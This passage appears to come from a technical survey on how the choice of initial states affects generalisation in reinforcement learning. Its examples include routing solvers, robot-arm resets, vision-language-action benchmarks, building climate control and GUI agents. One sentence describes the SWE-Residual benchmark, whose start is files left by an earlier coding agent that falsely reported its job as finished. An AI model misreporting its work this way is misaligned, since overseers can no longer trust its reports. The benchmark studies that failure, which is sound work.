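L is the length of the agent's tour and L* is the length of the shortest one. For example, the shortest tour of four cities at the corners of the unit square follows the sides and has length 4. A tour that uses two sides and both diagonals has length 2 + 2√2, or about 4.83, so its gap, L/L* − 1, is 20.7%. Doubling every distance on the map doubles both lengths and leaves the gap unchanged.

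Finding L* can be difficult. Fifty cities allow about 3 × 10⁶² tours, and nobody knows an exact algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of cities. Li and colleagues write that no such algorithm exists, but that is true only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved.

Small maps are easy in practice, however. Li and colleagues computed their gaps with Concorde, an exact solver that can take extremely long in the worst case. Two other classical programs, LKH and EAX, very often find the best tour but don't prove that it is optimal. In *Evolving Diverse TSP Instances by Means of Novel and Creative Mutation Operators*, Bossek, Kerschke and colleagues (2019) timed both on uniform maps of 500 cities. On average, LKH found the optimal tour in 0.7 seconds and EAX in 1.3 seconds.

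Although solving one 50-city map doesn't require a neural network, the speed of neural solvers is useful when a company has to plan thousands of routes at once or change them during the day.

The choice of maps affects classical solvers too. Bossek and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find 500-city maps that were easy for EAX and hard for LKH. On one set of these maps, EAX needed about a second. LKH failed to find the best tour in 22% of its runs, and its successful runs took 831 seconds on average. But variety alone doesn't make maps difficult. When the team produced 600 varied maps without searching for hard ones, neither solver had a substantial advantage.

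### Generators for clusters, lines and holes

Bossek and colleagues began with uniform maps and moved the cities using random operations. They designed the operations after looking at real maps, especially chip designs, which contain dense groups, empty areas, and points arranged in lines or grids. The three operations below correspond to the generators that Bonnet and colleagues later used, although the Jumanji paper describes its versions only in words. Here x is a city's old position and x′ is its new one.

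- **Uniform:** x = (u₁, u₂), where u₁ and u₂ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. This is the starting map.
- **Cluster:** draw a centre c anywhere in the square, pick some cities at random, and set x′ = c + ε. The noise ε is normally distributed, and its spread parameter is itself a random number between 0.001 and 0.3.
- **Linear compression:** draw a random straight line and pick some cities near it. If q is the point on the line closest to x, set x′ = q − m · (x − q). Here m = min(|τ|, 1), and τ is drawn from a standard normal distribution.
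- **Explosion:** draw a centre c and a radius r between 0.1 and 0.4. For every city within r of the centre, set x′ = c + (r + s) · (x − c) / ‖x − c‖, where s is an exponential random number with mean 0.1.

The table applies each operation to a city at (0.52, 0.46).

| Operation | Random draws | Calculation | New position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | c = (0.4, 0.3), ε = (0.03, −0.02) | c + ε | (0.43, 0.28) |
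| Linear compression | horizontal line at height 0.3, m = 0.25 | q = (0.52, 0.30); new height is 0.30 − 0.25 × 0.16 | (0.52, 0.26) |
| Explosion | c = (0.4, 0.3), r = 0.3, s = 0.05 | x − c = (0.12, 0.16), which has length 0.2; c + 0.35 × (0.6, 0.8) | (0.61, 0.58) |

The cluster operation places the city without regard to its original position. Compression moves the city from 0.16 above the line to 0.04 below it, changing sides because of the minus sign in the formula. In about a third of draws, |τ| is above 1 and the city ends up as far from the line as before. On average, the distance shrinks by about 37%, so one round of compression produces a loose band of cities rather than a sharp line.

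The explosion pushes the city just beyond the edge of the circle. If the city lands outside the square, the program moves it to a random position, so a few cities can reappear inside the hole. The formula printed in the paper has c − x instead of the x − c used above, which would move every city through the centre to the other side. It also gives the exponential distribution a parameter of 1/10. If this is a rate, the average push would be 10, ten times the width of the map. The published code, *R/mutator.explosion.R*, moves cities away from the centre and uses a rate of 10, as above. Plotting a few maps before training is a useful check when reimplementing a generator from a paper.

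Earlier work changed maps by adding a little noise to some cities or redrawing them at random. According to the software's GitHub description, such maps usually still look uniform after thousands of rounds. Redrawing a city uniformly can't change μ because it replaces one map with another from the same distribution.

The same operations can also be used to build tests. *Combinatorial Optimization with Policy Adaptation using Latent Space Search* (2023) applied nine of them, at increasing strength, to uniform maps for both the travelling salesman problem and vehicle routing. A graded test shows how quickly a solver gets worse as the maps move away from uniform, which a single shifted test set can't show.

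### Jumanji's test on chip designs

Bonnet and colleagues used their generators to test whether training on more varied maps improves performance on real ones. They trained two agents with the A2C algorithm and identical networks for 300 million steps each. One trained only on uniform maps, while every batch of the other's data combined tours from uniform, clustered, compressed and exploded maps.

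The test maps came from a public collection of 102 chip designs, each with between 131 and 744,710 points. The team made ten maps from each design, drawing 50 points at random for each map, for a total of 1,020. They used a smaller set of 102 maps, made the same way, to track progress during training.

The agent trained on uniform maps had a mean tour length of 6.090 (±0.029). The agent trained on maps from four generators averaged 5.815 (±0.025), about 4.5% shorter. On new uniform maps, the two agents did not differ significantly, although uniform maps made up only a quarter of the second agent's training if it was divided evenly among the generators.

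Both agents faced the same test maps, so map difficulty can't explain the difference between the agents. The experiment leaves several questions open.

The 1,020 maps are not fully independent, because the ten samples from each chip have the same overall shape. For the smallest design, two samples of 50 points from 131 have about 19 points in common. The paper doesn't say what the ± figures measure. If they are standard errors that treat all the maps as independent, the difference between the agents is about seven standard errors. If ten samples from a chip provide no more information than one, the standard errors should be √10 times as large, which reduces the difference to a little over two standard errors. The paper also describes only one agent of each kind, so some of the difference could come from a lucky training run.

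The paper gives no optimality gap for these maps, so it is unclear how close the agents' tours are to the best possible. To illustrate with invented averages, if the best tours averaged 5.7, the gaps would be 6.8% and 2.0%, and more varied training would have removed most of the avoidable distance. If the best tours averaged 5.4, the gaps would be 12.8% and 7.7%, and both agents would be poor. The exact solver Concorde could have found the best tours, since the maps have only 50 cities.

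The results don't show which generator helped, because no agent trained on uniform maps plus only one other kind of map. The clustered maps might account for the whole improvement, or the compressed maps might even have done some harm.

The main text describes an environment with 50 cities, but according to the appendix, the agents in this experiment trained on maps with 20. If the appendix is right, the test measured how well the agents handle larger maps as well as new shapes. The comparison would still be fair because both agents trained on the smaller maps, but the 4.5% would not be an effect of map shape alone.

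The generators imitate features that Bossek and colleagues had noticed in chip designs, and the test maps also came from chip designs. This is a reasonable way to prepare an agent for chips, but the result provides less evidence about delivery addresses, which might need different generators. The test maps aren't quite real problems. Each uses 50 random points from a design with thousands, which preserves the design's dense and empty regions but loses most of its fine grid.

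### Separating the shape of a map from its size

TSPLIB is a long-established library of travelling salesman problems, many from real applications, with maps that vary greatly in size. To address the size problem, Li and colleagues took a solver trained on 50-city maps and tested it on every flat TSPLIB map with up to 1,400 cities. The correlation between the number of cities and the optimality gap was 0.907, so size accounted for about 82% of the variation in the gap (0.907²), and any effect of shape was hard to see.

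TSPLib50 removes the effect of map size. Each of its 10,000 maps consists of 50 cities drawn at random from one TSPLIB map, much as in the Jumanji test. The solver trained on maps of the same size, so a large gap now points to an unfamiliar shape. As in the Jumanji test, one weakness is that the maps come from a much smaller number of sources.

The team added two artificial test sets. In one, the cities are drawn from several normal distributions (a Gaussian mixture), so they form clusters. In the other, they all lie along the main diagonal of the square, which leaves most of the map empty without creating separate clusters.

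### A curriculum that moves the cities

The best earlier method on unfamiliar maps was the hardness-adaptive curriculum, which Zeyang Zhang and others proposed in 2022. It starts from uniform maps and makes each one harder for the current solver. Let C_M(X) be the length of the tour that solver M finds on map X, and let M′ be a second solver used for comparison. The hardness of the map is

H(X, M) = (C_M(X) − C_M′(X)) / C_M′(X)

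This is an optimality gap with M′ in place of the best tour, and it works much like the estimated regret in other curricula. The method then calculates how a small movement of each city would change the hardness, and moves all the cities a little in the direction that raises it:

X′ = X + η · ∇H(X, M)

The number η sets the size of the step. During training, the method also gives harder maps more weight.

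A map that is hard for one solver may be easy for another, or for the same solver later in training. *DCL-GPGLS* (2026) accounts for this in large vehicle-routing problems. It evolves a population of rules for improving routes, rates every training instance by how the current rules perform on it, and recalculates the sampling probabilities after each generation.

Li and colleagues found that the hardness-adaptive curriculum moves cities only slightly. On a map with sides of length 1, coordinates changed by 0.077 on average, with a median of 0.023, so a uniform map still looks roughly uniform afterwards. On the four TSPLib50 maps where the solver did worst, wide empty spaces separated the groups of cities. The solver's tours on these maps crossed themselves, which the best tour on a flat map never needs to do, as in the four-corner example. Li and colleagues took these elementary mistakes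 as a sign that the solver had hardly ever trained on such maps.

### A learned map generator

Their solution, COGS (Combinatorial Optimization with Generative Sampling), replaces the uniform generator with a neural network that produces maps. It works as follows:

1. Write a simple generator that places cities in uniform clusters of varying size. If every cluster contains one city, the map is uniform.
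2. Train a variational autoencoder on these maps. This is a network that compresses each map into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the map from the list.
3. Freeze the network. To make a new map, draw a random list of numbers and let the network turn it into cities.
4. Apply one step of the hardness-adaptive curriculum to the new map.
5. Let the solver build a tour, and update it according to the tour's length, with more weight on harder maps.

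The generator can produce maps that fall between those it was trained on, such as one with two tight clusters and a loose scatter of other cities. The team did not train it on TSPLIB, so that TSPLib50 would remain a fair test. They suggest a company could train the generator on its own maps instead.

All the solvers started from the same kind of model, trained on uniform maps, and then continued training on different data. The team trained each version five times. The average gap across all of TSPLib50 was 2.495% with uniform training, 1.818% with the hardness-adaptive curriculum and 1.828% with COGS, so COGS was no better than the curriculum on average.

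On the worst 0.5% of maps, the gaps were 33.2%, 13.4% and 9.9%. The drop from 13.4% to 9.9% barely shows in the overall average, because a fall of 3.5 percentage points on one map in 200 changes that average by less than 0.02 points. A courier who pays for total distance would hardly notice the improvement, but one who has promised that no round will take more than 10% longer than necessary might care a great deal.

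The artificial maps showed larger differences. On Gaussian mixtures, the average gap was 9.10% with the curriculum and 5.70% with COGS. On diagonal maps, the gaps were 3.90% and 2.97%. On the worst 1% of Gaussian mixtures, the curriculum's gap was 220%, which means a tour more than three times as long as the best one. COGS reduced this gap to 70%, which would still be too large for planning deliveries.

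The team also removed parts of COGS to see which mattered. The table gives the gaps on the worst TSPLib50 maps. The figures for the curriculum alone on the worst 1% and 0.1% are calculated from the improvements the paper reports.

| Training maps | Worst 1% | Worst 0.5% | Worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with curriculum | 11.1% | 13.4% | 18.7% |
| Hand-written clusters, with curriculum | 9.4% | 11.1% | 16.3% |
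| Learned generator, without curriculum | 9.2% | 10.1% | 12.2% |
| Learned generator, with curriculum (COGS) | 8.7% | 9.9% | 13.7% |

On the worst 0.5% of maps, COGS improved on the curriculum by 3.5 points. The hand-written cluster generator, which needs no neural network, achieved 2.3 of those points on its own, and the learned generator added the other 1.2.

The curriculum contributed much less. Without it, the gap on the worst 0.5% of maps rose by only 0.2 points, and on the worst 0.1% it fell from 13.7% to 12.2%. The worst 0.1% is just ten maps, so this isn't strong evidence that the curriculum does harm, but it doesn't show that it helps there either.

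The study lacks an obvious control, a solver trained on the hand-written clusters without the curriculum, which would be the closest equivalent of Jumanji's four-generator agent. Since removing the curriculum made so little difference elsewhere, this simpler solver might achieve most of COGS's improvement.

### From points to road networks

The distance between two points on a flat map is the same in both directions, but by road it can differ. A customer 50 metres behind a van on a one-way street may be a kilometre's drive away. A real instance therefore needs a table with a separate entry for each direction. A generator that places points on a plane can't produce such a table, so these instances lie outside the support of μ for a solver trained on flat maps.

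In *RRNCO*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a problem generator from real road data. They chose 100 cities on six continents, from Manhattan-style grids to the medieval streets of Fez. In each city, they took a three-kilometre square and sampled 1,000 points along the streets, leaving out bridges, tunnels and motorways. An open-source route planner then computed the driving distance and time between every pair of points. To create an instance, the generator picks some of the 1,000 points, looks up the distances and times between them, and adds artificial details such as the size of each customer's order. This takes a few milliseconds, so a learning agent can have a new instance for every episode.

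The team trained on 80 of the cities and tested on new instances from those cities, on cities kept out of training, and on locations with a different, clustered distribution. They also trained solvers on artificial data and tested them on the real roads. MatNet is an earlier neural solver that takes distance tables as input, and RRNCO is the team's own solver. The table gives gaps for the travelling salesman problem, relative to the tours found by LKH3, a recent version of LKH.

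| Solver | Training data | Same cities | New cities | Clustered locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatNet | Artificial distance tables | 110.7% | 108.3% | 128.2% |
| MatNet | Real roads | 4.0% | 4.2% | 5.9% |
| RRNCO | Artificial distances with random noise | 7.7% | 8.0% | 12.2% |
| RRNCO | Real roads | 1.8% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Training on real data reduced MatNet's gap from 110.7% to 4.0%, and switching to the better network reduced it further to 1.8%. The choice of initial states therefore had a far larger effect than the choice of network. The effect was this large partly because the artificial tables were so poor, since adding even crude noise to artificial distances reduced RRNCO's gap to 7.7%.

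RRNCO did only about half a percentage point worse in new cities. This is a harder test than new samples from familiar chips or cities, because the solver had never trained on any of those streets. But all 100 maps were produced by the same software and cover a city-centre area of the same small size, so the test doesn't include rural rounds or whole metropolitan areas. The customers are also artificial, because the generator places them in proportion to street length, regardless of whether people live there.

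The clustered test shows why routing papers need to report the optimality gap. RRNCO did slightly worse on clustered locations than on familiar cities, with its gap rising from 1.8% to 2.3%. Its mean tour length still fell from 39.1 to 12.4, because the stops were closer together.

Several older solvers did much worse on these roads. POMO, which takes only coordinates as input, had gaps of 34% in familiar cities and 147% on clustered locations. Son and colleagues didn't retrain it on the new data, so these gaps reflect both the unfamiliar maps and a more basic limitation, which is that coordinates don't show which streets are one-way.

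*RADAR* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how a network should represent a distance table. It uses singular value decomposition, which approximates a large table by combining a few simple patterns, to give each location two descriptions, one as a place to leave and one as a place to arrive. Ten patterns retain about 85% of the information in the table. The team trained the network on synthetic instances with 100 locations and tested it on instances with up to 1,000 without further training. They report better results than earlier neural solvers on synthetic problems and on Son and colleagues' road data.

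### Classical solvers as the reference

Son and colleagues also tested vehicle routing, where vehicles of limited capacity share the customers, and a version in which each customer must receive a delivery within a certain time window. The reference solver was LKH3 for the travelling salesman problem and PyVRP for the other two. OR-Tools is Google's general optimisation software. These are the results for new cities:

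| Problem | RRNCO | OR-Tools | Reference solver's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 2.3% in 23 seconds | 3.2% in 7 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Vehicle routing | 3.6% in 26 seconds | 4.0% in 7 hours | 7 hours |
| Vehicle routing with time windows | 3.8% in 52 seconds | 1.4% in 7 hours | 7 hours |

RRNCO was hundreds of times faster than the reference solvers. It found better routes than OR-Tools on two of the three problems, but OR-Tools found better routes on the third, which has time windows. The specialised classical solvers found the best routes on all three.

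RRNCO ran on a graphics processor after about 24 hours of training on four larger ones, so its speed is useful only to someone who solves many similar problems. The classical solvers had long time limits. Good solvers often make most of their improvement early, but the comparison doesn't show how good their routes would have been after 26 seconds. LKH3 and PyVRP also don't prove that their routes are optimal, so the true optimality gaps could be somewhat larger than those in the table.

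In all these tests, travel times stay fixed once the episode begins. Son and colleagues also used a public benchmark with random, time-dependent traffic, so there is intrinsic stochasticity within each episode as well as variation between maps. RRNCO had the lowest average cost, at 601.0, and took 0.2 seconds. OR-Tools found a valid solution for only 24% of the instances within its 1,000-second time limit. RF, an older neural solver that doesn't take distance tables as input, nearly matched RRNCO with 602.2 in 0.05 seconds, although on real roads without random traffic its gap on vehicle routing in new cities had been 22%, against RRNCO's 3.6%.

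## Robots, buildings and computer tasks

Initial states for robot tasks are harder to produce than routing instances, which are tables of numbers that a program can fill with any values. In a robot task, two objects can't occupy the same space, and a gripper that starts out holding a peg must hold it firmly enough that the peg doesn't fall out at the first step.

### Resets for a robot arm

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, present OmniReset, a system that generates varied starts for simulated robot arms. The tasks include pushing a peg into a hole, screwing a leg onto a table and fitting a drawer into its cabinet. An arm that always starts with an empty gripper will rarely complete any of these by chance, so it gets little reward to learn from. OmniReset is a restart distribution for such tasks. The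 user names the object to move, its goal positions and the region where the arm can work, and the system does the rest:

1. It calculates 1,000 ways to grip the object.
2. It places the object at the goal and knocks it loose with small random forces. This produces partly finished assemblies, such as a peg halfway into its hole.
3. It combines these grips and positions into four kinds of start:
   - **Reaching:** the object lies somewhere on the table and the gripper is at a random place in the workspace.
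   - **Near the object:** the object lies on the table and the gripper is close to one of the grips, either open or closed.
   - **Stable grasp:** the gripper holds the object in mid-air.
   - **Near the goal:** the object is in a partly finished position and the gripper is at it.
4. It checks each candidate for collisions, runs the simulator for a few steps to let things settle, and discards invalid states.
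5. It stores the remaining states on the graphics processor. Each reset draws one of them uniformly at random.

The agent gets no guidance on how to move from one kind of start to another. PPO agents first learned to succeed from starts near the goal and later from starts farther back, although the distribution of starts never changed. They also ignored starts that didn't help. For example, the drawer agent had practised with the drawer firmly in its gripper, but ended up flipping the drawer over and pushing it in.

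The simulation tests used only reaching starts, from which the arm has to do the whole task. The agents succeeded 95% of the time with the peg, 94% with the table leg and 90% with the drawer. Three rival methods each received 100 successful demonstrations, while OmniReset received none. They made some progress when the object always started within the same 2 cm square, but struggled when it could start anywhere in an area of 40 by 30 cm.

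Two of the three rival methods also began training episodes partway through the task, at states taken from the demonstrations. So starting near the goal was not enough, and the variety of starts probably mattered too. A separate test on the table leg supports this, since learning was slower and less successful with a narrower range of grips. OmniReset needs a lot of computing power. With fewer simulations running in parallel, agents improved when they started near the goal but not on the full task.

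### From the simulator to the physical arm

In simulation, the agent received the exact position of every object, information a physical robot doesn't have. Yin and colleagues therefore recorded 80,000 simulated runs as camera images and trained a second network to imitate the agent from the images alone. They used domain randomisation throughout, varying the lighting, textures, camera positions, masses and friction.

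| Success rate | Peg | Table leg | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent, simulation | 95.0% | 93.9% | 89.6% |
| Camera-based agent, simulation | 55.5% | 43.7% | 84.0% |
| Camera-based agent, physical arm | 85.4% | 56.4% | 15.4% |
| Camera-based agent, physical arm, first try | 22.0% | 43.6% | 5.8% |
| Imitation of 100 real demonstrations, physical arm | 2.4% | 1.8% | 1.9% |

The imitation baseline in the last row succeeded once on each task, out of 41 physical trials with the peg, 55 with the leg and 52 with the drawer. The method it was compared with did far better, but that method learned from 80,000 simulated runs and the baseline from 100 demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from varied starts.

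The peg result looks better on the physical arm than in simulation because a physical trial counted as a failure only if a person had to intervene. The robot could drop the peg and try again, and only 9 of its 35 successes came on the first try.

Flipping the drawer requires precise movements, and small differences between the simulated and physical arm were enough to spoil them. These differences shift the transitions, so no choice of starting positions can remove them. Agents trained with realistic joint friction from the beginning learned poorly, so the team trained them without friction first and then added it gradually.

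The physical tests varied where the objects lay but kept much else the same. The team stuck the peg hole and the tabletop to the bench, put a bracket behind the drawer's cabinet and mounted a stage light above the workspace. They didn't count trials in which the robot tore a fixture loose. They trained several agents and picked the one that performed best under random errors in its simulated movements. OmniReset's results therefore carried over to a carefully prepared bench for two of the three tasks.

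### What happens when the usual start changes

Most robot-learning results come from much narrower tests. LIBERO is a standard set of simulated tasks for vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Most of these models learn by imitating demonstrations rather than by trial and error. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are its training tasks with the objects moved so slightly that a person can't see the difference. Many models score above 90% on these test tasks.

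*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven features of these tasks, one at a time, and tested ten models. The table shows success rates for four models and four changes. The last row shows the average drop in success rate for all ten models, calculated from the paper's results.

| Model | Original | Arm's starting pose | Object layout | Camera | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
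| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 37.2% | 77.1% | 59.7% | 81.5% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 6.6% | 70.4% | 15.8% | 61.0% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 24.8% | 70.3% | 66.4% | 63.3% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 50.3% | 34.3% | 4.3% | 71.8% |
| Average loss, ten models (points) | | 60.1 | 29.7 | 62.1 | 25.3 |

The reset sets all four features, so they all belong to the initial state in the full sense. But only changes to the pose and the layout alter the physical situation. Moving the camera changes the robot's view of the same scene, and rewording the instruction changes neither the scene nor the view. On average, a new arm pose lowered performance about as much as a new camera position and more than twice as much as a new wording.

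The small loss from rewording is misleading. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate hardly changed on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the robot usually went for the original object. Training had always paired each instruction with the same scene, just as CoinRun's training levels had always placed the coin at the end.

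The layout column also combines two different changes. For five of the models, adding distracting objects made little difference, while moving the target object caused a large drop in performance. Zhou and colleagues found that OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the target was moved more than about 0.2 units, while the newer π0.5 lasted until about 0.4. The paper doesn't define the unit, but if it is a metre, 20 cm is not a small displacement on a tabletop. The robots reached for where the object had been in training, even when the team had removed it from the scene.

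OpenVLA and π0 scored zero on the LIBERO-Goal tasks under LIBERO-PRO's position changes, while π0.5 scored 38%. Changes to an object's appearance, the instruction's wording or the background generally lowered scores less, though this varied between models. LIBERO-PRO inconsistently describes the models as both very sensitive to paraphrase and unaffected by an instruction made of random letters.

Combining changes lowered success rates more than expected from their separate effects. Suppose OpenVLA-OFT succeeds 97% of the time normally, 60% with a moved camera and 37% with a new arm pose. If the two losses were independent, the success rate with both changes would be 60 × 37 / 97, or about 23%. Fei and colleagues tested each pair of changes 2,000 times and found that actual success was consistently below such estimates.

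They also tried to fix the weakness with more varied training data. They replayed LIBERO's recorded movements in altered scenes and kept over 20,000 runs that still succeeded. After training on these, success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. With a new arm pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%, probably because the new data didn't vary the arm's pose. Replaying old movements can't easily produce that variation, since the same movements end in a different place when the arm starts from a different pose.

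Neither paper includes a model trained on changed arm poses, so the new poses might simply have been harder. Later results make this unlikely. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 96.2% of LIBERO-Plus tasks with a changed arm pose, compared with 98.2% of the original tasks, but in only 60.9% of tasks with a moved camera. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested another model that had trained only on standard LIBERO. It scored 96.75% on standard LIBERO, 60.8% with changed poses and 65.7% with moved cameras.

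Averages over all the changes can hide such weaknesses. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a new model came fourth out of fourteen on LIBERO-Plus overall, but succeeded only 9.8% of the time when the camera was moved. All these tests show which models depend on a familiar start, but they took place in simulation, so they don't measure how often a physical robot would fail.

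### Six thousand buildings

Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026), in *Building2Building*, apply the same idea to heating and cooling. The agent adjusts fans, dampers and air temperatures in a building simulated by EnergyPlus, an established engineering program. Its reward at each five-minute step is

r = −(1/Z) · Σ (T − T\*)² − w · E/τ

where the sum runs over the building's Z zones, T is a zone's temperature and T\* its target. E is the energy used, τ is the average use of a conventional controller, and w sets how much energy matters.

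The generators produced 1,000 buildings of each of six types: houses, restaurants, warehouses, shops, and small and medium offices. The commercial buildings vary in size, orientation, window area, insulation, air leakage and climate, with 16 locations across North America. Limits based on building standards keep the combinations plausible, so a building in a cold climate won't have walls designed for Florida. The houses imitate the housing stock of Québec.

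For each type, 90% of the buildings are used for training and 10% for testing, and both sets include every location. Agents are therefore tested on new buildings but not new climates, which makes this test easier in that respect than the routing tests on cities excluded from training.

The benchmark has four kinds of test, and most of them go beyond the initial state:

| Test | What changes | Component |
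|---|---|---|
| Goal adaptation | Target temperatures and the weight on energy | Reward |
| Dynamics adaptation | Size, insulation and climate, within one building type | Transitions, or the initial state if it includes the building |
| Action-space transfer | Which equipment the agent can adjust | Set of actions |
| Cross-domain generalisation | Type of building | States, actions and transitions |

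Like the slippery floor in the corridor, insulation counts as part of the initial state if the state includes it, and as part of the transitions otherwise. None of the tests changes only the building's starting temperature.

The main experiment on dynamics used houses in winter with a constant target temperature. Taboga and colleagues compared three kinds of PPO agent on 100 test houses. Each specialist agent trained on a single test house. A general agent got a new training house at every reset. An informed agent also got a new training house at every reset, along with five facts about each house, including its floor area and year of construction.

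The specialists did best by a wide margin, followed by the informed agent and then the general one, so information about the house evidently helped. Both multi-house agents kept temperatures near the target in most houses but failed badly in a few, while the specialists were consistent. But the multi-house agents may not have had enough training. An episode lasts 90 days, or 25,920 steps, and training lasted 4 million steps. If that total covers all 16 parallel simulations, an agent trained in at most 160 of the 900 training houses, most of them once.

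The benchmark scores each agent by dividing its return by that of a conventional controller. Returns are negative, so an agent with a score below 1 beats the controller. Specialist agents on eight houses had a median score of 0.09 in one season, which corresponds to about 30% of the controller's typical temperature error (√0.09 = 0.3). In the other season their median was 3.23 and none beat the controller. An agent can therefore score poorly in a new building because it never learned the task, rather than because it failed to transfer. The controller also had an advantage, since the team had tuned its settings on the test buildings.

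One agent trained on shops, restaurants and two kinds of office, then beat the conventional controller in some of 20 unseen buildings. Its transformer network treats each zone and piece of equipment as a separate item, so the number of inputs can vary. The paper gives no results for the benchmark's own cross-domain tests, such as training on shops and testing on warehouses.

Taboga and colleagues did not use a physical building. They cite a 2019 project in which agents trained in an EnergyPlus simulation worked directly in a real building, but the simulation had been matched to that building beforehand. They also cite a review that found inconsistent savings across more than a hundred field trials of advanced building controls.

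### Desktop tasks that someone has already begun

A language model can act as an agent by reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. The initial state is then the condition of the computer, including open windows, settings and files. Benchmarks usually start each task from one standard state, but people often ask for help partway through a job.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *WorldGUI*, took 111 tasks in ten applications, such as Excel and a video player, and created 500 further versions with the same goals but different starting states. Before the agent takes over, a script performs "pre-actions", which may complete part of the task, open an unrelated window or switch to another tab. Annotators checked that each version was still solvable. Because the script uses ordinary clicks, the agent could also have reached every new starting state from the standard one.

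The table gives success rates, calculated from the paper's results for five groups of applications.

| | Standard start | Varied starts | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 91.9% | 83.8% | 8.1 |
| WorldGUI-Agent with GPT-5.1 | 67.6% | 41.0% | 26.6 |
| Agent S2 | 45.0% | 31.8% | 13.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 39.6% | 20.0% | 19.6 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 23.4% | 9.8% | 13.6 |

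Human scores, a rough check on difficulty, fell by 8 points, so the varied starts were somewhat harder for everyone, but every agent lost more. The number of points an agent lost also depends on how good it was to begin with. WorldGUI-Agent, the team's own system, lost the most points but kept 61% of its success rate, while UI-TARS-1.5 kept 42%. The models behind these agents date from 2025 or earlier, so the absolute scores are out of date.

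WorldGUI-Agent with GPT-5.1 solved 34% of the tasks where it first had to leave an unrelated window or state, and 43% where the script had made a small change such as switching tabs. It solved 52% where the script had already done some of the work, compared with 68% from the standard start, even though less work remained. Agents often failed to notice completed steps. For example, if the plan includes opening a menu that is already open, clicking the menu closes it.

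Later benchmarks extend the idea to other kinds of software. *SWE-Residual* (2026) gives a coding agent the files left by an earlier agent that wrongly reported the job as finished. The request and the hidden tests stay the same, so only the starting state differs from a clean run. In *AndroidReality* (2026), eight open-source phone agents lost between 13 and 36 points under realistic disturbances. Changes to the phone's state lowered scores the most. Agents coped better with taps that failed to register, but only because they tend to repeat an action when the screen doesn't change.

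### Task generators as reset functions

Language models also train on puzzles with answers that a program can check. An episode can be a single step, in which the question is the initial state, the whole answer is the action, and the checker supplies the reward. The only randomness in such an environment is the choice of question, so the program that writes the questions acts as the reset function.

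*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 such generators, for subjects from algebra to board games. Their settings control difficulty (the number of nodes in a graph), structure (the depth of a proof) or style (the names of variables), so changing them changes μ. The paper presents unlimited new questions as a way to prevent memorisation, and says that no two are identical. That can't be true for every setting, because one task is to spell a word backwards and there are only 17,576 possible three-letter strings.

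OpenAI's o3-mini scored 72 points lower on hard code questions than on easy ones, and the gap for graph questions was 34 points. Nobody had trained the model specifically on the easy settings, so these gaps reflect differences in difficulty, like those between lightly and heavily scrambled Rubik's Cubes.

The training experiments are more informative about generalisation. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on one category of puzzle and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic puzzles raised its algebra score from 24% to 53% and its geometry score from 1% to 23%. Some of this improvement may come from learning to present answers in the required format, which earned a separate reward. Training on algebra or games slightly lowered the score on ARC, a set of visual pattern puzzles.

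Training on generated mathematics also improved results on questions from outside the library. The same model's score on the MATH benchmark rose from 48.5% to 58.2%. A Llama model of similar size gained 1.1 points on MATH, and both models gained half a point on the school-level GSM8K test. These three smaller gains could be chance.

Reasoning Gym is limited to single questions, but a generator can also build environments for an agent to interact with. *STAMP* (2026) creates small phone apps from two seeds. One determines the app's appearance and content, and the other determines the structure of the task, such as comparing dates on three different pages. A researcher can therefore change either the app or the task while keeping the other fixed.

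### Bringing a real system to its starting state

A simulator can load any state it can represent. OmniReset can begin an episode with a peg already gripped in mid-air and repeat that exact start thousands of times. With a physical arm, a person or the robot itself has to put the peg there. In their physical tests, Yin and colleagues reset the arm's joints only once, at the beginning, then let the robot run continuously. Each later trial began with the arm where the previous trial had left it, so the starts were not independent draws from a fixed distribution.

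Time also limits testing on the physical arm. Simulating 80,000 runs took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. The arm completed 41 peg trials in about 25 minutes, and at that rate 80,000 would take 34 days of continuous running.

Computers are easier to reset if the researcher controls the whole machine. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) describes a typical method. To recreate a task's starting state, the team restores a shared snapshot of a prepared Windows or Ubuntu system, then repeats the steps recorded in that task's file, such as copying in a document and opening a program. Websites can also be reset this way if researchers build them. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) has ten purpose-built sites and 1,800 tasks, each with a fixed seed for its world, so the same clicks always have the same results.

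Researchers cannot restore a live website to an earlier state unless they run it. *WebHarbor* (2026) lists changing content, bot detection and regional restrictions among the obstacles to controlled experiments. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) adds that results can depend on the time of day and the user's location. Two agents tested an hour apart may have faced different initial states without anyone knowing. Waiting for a site to change is also an impractical way to test for shift because, as *TimeWarp* (2026) notes, important changes usually take a long time.

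*OpenWebRL* (2026) trains agents on live sites. Each episode gets a fresh, isolated browser, which clears old cookies but can't undo anything the agent did on the site's servers. The system retries pages that fail to load, and it can blacklist sites that keep failing or that block automated visitors. This makes training more stable but changes the initial-state distribution μ, because the agent practises only on sites that load reliably and allow automated visitors.

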